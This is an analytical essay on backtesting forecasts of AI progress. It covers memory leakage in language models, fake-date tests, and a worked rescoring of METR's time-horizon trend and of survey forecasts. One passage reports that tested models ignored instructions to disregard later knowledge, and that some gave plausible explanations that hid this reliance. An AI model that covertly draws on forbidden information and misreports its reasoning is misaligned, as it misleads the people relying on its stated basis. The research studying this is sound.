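Current language models have usually read about what happened after the date being tested, so using one in place of a person doesn't remove the problem of memory. This affects a model asked to make a forecast from the benchmark scores of January 2023, and also one asked to read old news reports and rate how strongly they pointed to faster progress. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by a company that sells AI forecasts, compares this to evaluating a human trader. Asking a trader today won't reveal what they would have done before the Brexit vote, because they can't forget the result.

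Researchers often tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether this works by giving a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation for a past date and telling it to use no other knowledge from the three years before that date or from any later time. One version of the prompt gave the true date, such as 15 May 2005. The other had the same figures but gave the date as 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should make the same forecasts in both cases.

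Researchers tested three open-weight models from 2025, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. For each date they collected 100 forecasts per prompt of the interest rate, inflation and growth a year ahead. All three models failed the test for all three quantities, because their forecasts changed when the same figures were given a different date. This held even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008 with the true date, the models mostly treated them as the start of a recession and forecast low values. When the same figures were dated 2030, the forecasts were higher.

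The models' explanations did not reliably show whether their forecasts relied on later information. Kimi-K2's explanations often mentioned events from the forbidden period. DeepSeek-V3.1's usually gave a plausible economic argument based on the figures in the prompt, and only the comparison with the fake date raised suspicion.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a model used later knowledge, because it might be reacting to the year itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev also compared forecasts for different dates up to 2035. Most of the differences were much smaller than those in the main test, but for Qwen3 with the figures for early 2025 they were about as large. A model can also pass the test if it uses later knowledge in both versions.

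In a second test, the models could use everything up to the forecast date, and all three failed again. This may be partly because a model's training data contains a great deal about the background to May 2021 and very little about the month after the model's release. If so, a backtest could overstate how well the model will forecast future events, even when the model has no information about the outcome being tested.

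A similar test using AI history would have to disguise the data more, because a table that mentions GPT-4 reveals its date. The tester could call the models A, B and C, rename the benchmarks, and shift all the dates by ten years.

The questions can also reveal the answers. If someone in 2026 scores the question "Will an AI system do this by 2030?", the answer is probably yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, since the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such dataset, simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions. A tester should keep only questions whose answer could have been confirmed either way by the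 time of scoring.

Web search lets in later information even with a date limit, because sites update pages without changing the date and search engines rank old pages by what has become important since. *Pitfalls* describes a search for "wuhan" limited to results from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which the pandemic made famous a year later. An AI backtest that used METR's live page would have the same problem.

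FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question when it is asked, and later lets its forecasting system search only those pages, not the live web. This works well for questions asked at the time. But a tester who writes a question in 2026 and wants to backtest it on the web of 2022 would have to rely on dated archives.

The safest rule is to use a model released before the outcome occurred, because a model's release date is more reliable than its stated knowledge cutoff. *Pitfalls* describes a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that gave the correct date for a mid-November meeting when the prompt gave a later cutoff. This may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed the meeting in October. Outcomes can still leak if the developer updates the model after release or adds recent facts to its standing instructions, though FutureSearch says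 it has never seen this happen in its own tests.

The drawback of this rule is that older models are weaker. FutureSearch estimates that testing on events more than about a year old would require using models from the previous generation, which are much weaker. Researchers have trained series of models, each on text up to a given year, but according to Eliseev and Seleznev these are several orders of magnitude smaller than current models.

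Using a language model only to code old documents reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Eliseev and Seleznev cite work by Crane and colleagues in which models asked to recall past US growth figures gave a mixture of vintages. A model asked for the score that GPT-4 "originally" had could do the same, so the tester should give it the dated document to copy the figure from. For ratings that need judgement, the tester can have the model rate each document twice, once as written and once with the names disguised and the dates moved. If the ratings change, they can't count as evidence of what a reader in 2023 would have concluded.

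## A backtest of the time-horizon trend, step by step

METR's time-horizon trend works well as an example because METR published the inputs, the forecasting rule and several later measurements. The forecast origin is the end of March 2025, shortly after the paper came out. The targets are the 50% time horizons of three later models: GPT-5 (7 August 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026).

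### What a forecaster had in March 2025

The original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model at the time, a time horizon of around 50 minutes in the abstract and 59 minutes in the results. METR's January 2026 list of old estimates gives a third figure, 56 minutes, which a tester should not use in a backtest with a March 2025 origin.

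 Of the two March values, 59 is the more precise. Starting from 50 would lower every forecast by 0.24 doublings.

The long-run trend had a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. Kwa and colleagues also reported a faster trend since 2024. They gave a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models, and about three months when they used only the longer tasks. They had much less confidence in this recent trend because only six models from 2024 and 2025 supported it.

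A forecaster could also start from the fitted line instead of the newest model. In the paper's central estimate, the long-run trend reaches 167 hours in late 2029. Counting back from mid-November 2029 at 212 days per doubling puts the line at about 36 minutes when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. This figure is approximate, since moving the 2029 date by six weeks shifts the line by 0.2 doublings, but it fits the paper's remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the trend.

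### Three projections

If $h_0$ is the starting value, $d$ the number of days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release on 24 February 2025, and $T$ the doubling time, the forecast is

$$\hat h = h_0 \times 2^{d/T}.$$

GPT-5 came out 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the long-run trend gives $59 \times 2^{164/212} \approx 101$ minutes. The other forecasts, in minutes, follow in the same way:

| Model | Days | 212-day doubling, from the last point | 212-day doubling, from the fitted line | 104-day doubling, from the last point |
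|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 101 | 61 | 176 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 144 | 87 | 364 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 183 | 110 | 592 |

Starting from the last point assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over the trend was real and would last, while starting from the trend line treats that lead as noise or a temporary jump. Nothing published by March 2025 could show which was right, so a tester should report both forecasts.

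The forecasts also use release dates that nobody knew in March 2025. A release one month later would raise the forecast from the long-run trend by 0.14 doublings and the forecast from the faster trend by 0.29.

### The scores

The errors below are in doublings, with a minus sign where the forecast was too low:

| Model and measurement | Measured, minutes | 212 days, last point | 212 days, fitted line | 104 days, last point |
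|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original tasks | 138 | −0.45 | −1.2 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5, January 2026 tasks | 214 | −1.08 | −1.8 | −0.28 |
| Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 | −1.00 | −1.7 | +0.33 |
| Opus 4.5, January 2026 tasks | 320 | −1.15 | −1.9 | +0.19 |
| Opus 4.6, as first published | 870 | −2.25 | −3.0 | −0.56 |
| Opus 4.6, after the March 2026 correction | 719 | −1.97 | −2.7 | −0.28 |
| Opus 4.6, corrected, private tasks only | 431 | −1.24 | −2.0 | +0.46 |

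The long-run trend's forecasts were too low every time. For GPT-5, using METR's new measurement instead of the original more than doubles the error. The forecast of 101 minutes is inside the original 95% interval of 68 to 281 minutes but below the new interval of 117 to 480 minutes. Likewise, the forecast of 144 minutes for Opus 4.5 is inside the original interval but below the new one.

Restating the GPT-5 forecast as a multiple of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon hardly helps. The error is then −0.53 on the original tasks and −1.06 on the new ones. METR's new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate far more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so a change of scale shared by both models can't explain the difference.

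The faster trend did much better. Its first two forecasts were too high on the original tasks, and its GPT-5 forecast was too low on the new tasks, but none of its errors exceeds 0.56 doublings. The paper's rougher figure, a doubling time of three months, would have given forecasts of about 206, 472 and 823 minutes. On the new tasks, the GPT-5 forecast would have been very close, but the Opus 4.5 forecast would have been 0.56 doublings too high.

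METR's later estimate of the trend since 2024, a doubling time of 89 days, isn't a fair basis for forecasting GPT-5, because METR fitted it to data that included GPT-5. It gives 212 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly the remeasured 214, but this match doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the result. For Opus 4.5, the same rate gives a forecast 0.63 doublings too high.

The error for Opus 4.6 is the largest and the least certain. METR's interval is very wide, but the long-run forecast of about 3 hours still falls below its lower end of about 5 hours. There is no measurement of Opus 4.6 on the original tasks. Converting its 719 minutes to the original scale gives 671 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the linking model and 464 with GPT-5, which would reduce the error to between 1.3 and 1.9 doublings. These figures are rough because the linking values predate METR's March 2026 correction.

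The November 2026 task set of Kinniment and colleagues offers another possible outcome, but its values would also need converting to the original scale.

### How much hindsight remains

For the March 2025 origin, the backtest is pseudo-out-of-sample, the third of Diebold's four grades. The starting value, the doubling times and the exponential curve were all public by then. Kwa and colleagues forecast when the time horizon would reach 167 hours but published no forecast for these three models, so the backtest does not count as a recorded forecast.

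The choice of targets still involves some hindsight. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before Opus 4.5, and METR measured it at 173 minutes on the original tasks. The long-run forecast for that day was 142 minutes, an error of −0.29. Using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the target instead of Opus 4.5 therefore makes the long-run trend look fairly accurate. A rule such as "the highest value that METR has published for any model released by the target date" would remove that choice.

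The choice between the two trends is a more serious problem. Someone in March 2025 would probably have relied on the seven-month doubling time, which was the paper's main result. Presenting only the 104-day forecast today would credit that person with a choice that became attractive later.

Opinions recorded during 2025 show how open the question was. After GPT-5's release, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year. He had earlier seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. That was 1.8 doublings above the original GPT-5 measurement but 1.2 above the January 2026 remeasurement, which also increased the slow forecast's error.

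### The same trend at 80% success

The March 2025 paper also supports a forecast of the 80% time horizon. It reports a horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of 213 days. Extending that trend gives 26 minutes for GPT-5, 36 for Opus 4.5 and 46 for Opus 4.6.

For GPT-5, tdo reported METR's figure as 25 minutes, almost exactly the forecast. METR's first figures for the other two were 27 and 63 minutes, so the errors were +0.43 and −0.45 doublings. The 104-day rate, which was much more accurate at 50% success, would have given 45, 93 and 151 minutes, which are too high by 0.8, 1.8 and 1.3 doublings.

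So the better rule depends on the success rate. The newer models completed some very long tasks while failing some short ones, which raised their 50% time horizons much more than their 80% ones. The statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 accounts for part of the difference. A tester who had not chosen the success rate beforehand could support either trend, even with correctly dated data.

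### An origin in early 2024

With the origin moved back to 1 January 2024, five of the models that METR later measured were already out. On the original tasks, their time horizons were about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, and 5.4 and 8.5 minutes for the two versions of GPT-4. A straight line through the logarithms of these horizons has a doubling time of 214 days, almost the same as in the 2025 paper. Extended to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, the line gives a horizon of 37 minutes. The figure in METR's original list is 56 minutes, so the forecast is only 0.6 doublings too low at a lead of almost 14 months.

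Despite its apparent success, this is only a truncated-data backtest, because the measure did not exist at the time. RE-Bench came out in November 2024, and METR wrote the very short tasks even later. The test shows only what someone would have seen if they had already had METR's measure.

The forecast is also sensitive to revisions in its inputs. Replacing two of the five inputs, the GPT-4 values, with those of January 2026 (3.5 and 3.6 minutes) lengthens the doubling time to 247 days and cuts the forecast by more than half, to 17 minutes. That is 1.8 doublings below the new measurement of 60 minutes.

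Without the very short tasks, only the two GPT-4 versions, released 237 days apart, would have useful values. The original estimates for these two models imply a doubling time of about one year, and the new ones imply about 16 years. Kwa and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their first data had only two models from 2023 and very wide error bars, so they extended the series back to GPT-2.

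Forecasting from the earlier date also reverses the ranking of the rules. In March 2025, extrapolating the most recent trend was more accurate than extrapolating the long-run trend at 50% success. In January 2024, the recent trend between the two GPT-4 versions would have given 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original values, which is 1.4 doublings too low. The long-run trend was 0.6 doublings too low.

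### How much three outcomes can show

The three forecasts from March 2025 share a starting value, a slope and the first 164 days of progress. If each day's departure from the trend is independent of the others, the errors at two lead times $\ell_1 < \ell_2$ have a correlation of $\sqrt{\ell_1/\ell_2}$. That is 0.77 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and 0.89 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Three errors in the same direction are therefore not much stronger evidence than one.

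The long-run trend from this origin was too slow for the best 50% time horizons, and its published uncertainty does not explain the error. Even the fastest doubling time in the interval, 171 days, would have given Opus 4.6 a time horizon of only 240 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had warned that real forecasts would have larger errors than their extrapolation, because the interval did not cover changes in the trend.

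The errors cannot show when the trend changed, because the timing depends on the task set. Nearly all of the error for Opus 4.5 had already appeared with GPT-5 in August 2025 on the January 2026 tasks, but less than half had on the original tasks. The errors also cannot show how often a seven-month trend fails or whether the faster trend is generally a better guide. Answering those questions would require more forecast origins, and METR's data from before March 2025 can provide only truncated-data tests.

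### What people forecast for 2025

For 2025 there are also recorded forecasts. In its review of the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025. The starting values below include o3's results, which OpenAI announced shortly before the year began:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | "No change" error |
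|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified, % | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | +7.1 | −9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), % | 35 | 62 | 82 | −20 | −47 |
| OSWorld (computer use), % | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | −12.6 | −48.1 |
| FrontierMath, % | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | −0.7 | −16.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, $bn | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | −14.4 | −25.7 |
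| Americans naming technology as the top problem, % | 0.45 | 2 | 0.625 | +1.4 | −0.2 |

The median forecast beat a forecast of "no change" on every question except the one about public concern. It was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The RE-Bench result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher.

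Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

The revenue forecast was 0.93 doublings too low, about as far off as the long-run trend was for Opus 4.5. Epoch AI thinks this was mainly because revenue grew extraordinarily fast, by a factor of about 4.8. But the survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the combined total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the forecasters' growth factor of 3.4 to the later total would have given nearly $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for almost half of the error.

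The participants did not all have the same information either. The survey's organisers updated its reference scores several weeks after it opened, so some people apparently started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified and others from 71.7%. Anyone scoring a recorded forecast therefore needs to know what information the forecaster had seen, as well as what they predicted.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three levels rose. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the results differ noticeably from those on the benchmark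 questions.

These forecasters were atypical. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Those who gave later dates did slightly better on the survey, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Benchmark tasks or real work

All the time-horizon scores above treat performance on METR's tasks as the outcome that matters. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the results reveal little about real work because the tasks are too unrealistic and the group of people who set the times is too small and biased. METR had already acknowledged several ways its tasks differ from real work. Programs score the tasks automatically, the environments rarely change on their own, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result.

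To measure the effect, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", meaning features such as unclear feedback or limited resources. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. However, success rates rose about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. In a separate test on five real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The choice of whose time to count could therefore change a time horizon by more than a factor of ten.

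If every model's time horizon were 18 times shorter on real work, the starting value and the outcome would both shrink by that factor, and the backtest's error in doublings would stay the same. The criticism affects the trend only if the gap between benchmarks and real work changes over time.

Naam claims in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real tasks is growing. Using company data from 2026, he estimates that the 80% time horizon on real research tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert general benchmark scores into METR's units are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

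OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026), has more mixed results. The estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems.

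METR's success curve can turn these figures into rough time horizons. The calculation places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. The 50% time horizon is then about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% time horizon barely grows, from 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is based on only two points, which is very little evidence, and the 80% values are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of work in October than in March.

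Still, the pattern resembles the one in METR's 2025 data, with fast growth at 50% success and slower growth at 80%. Naam's slow trend and METR's fast one may therefore differ partly because they use different success rates, as well as different kinds of work. OpenAI's monthly figures begin in January 2026, so they can't be used to rescore the forecasts for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 against real research work from when those models were released.
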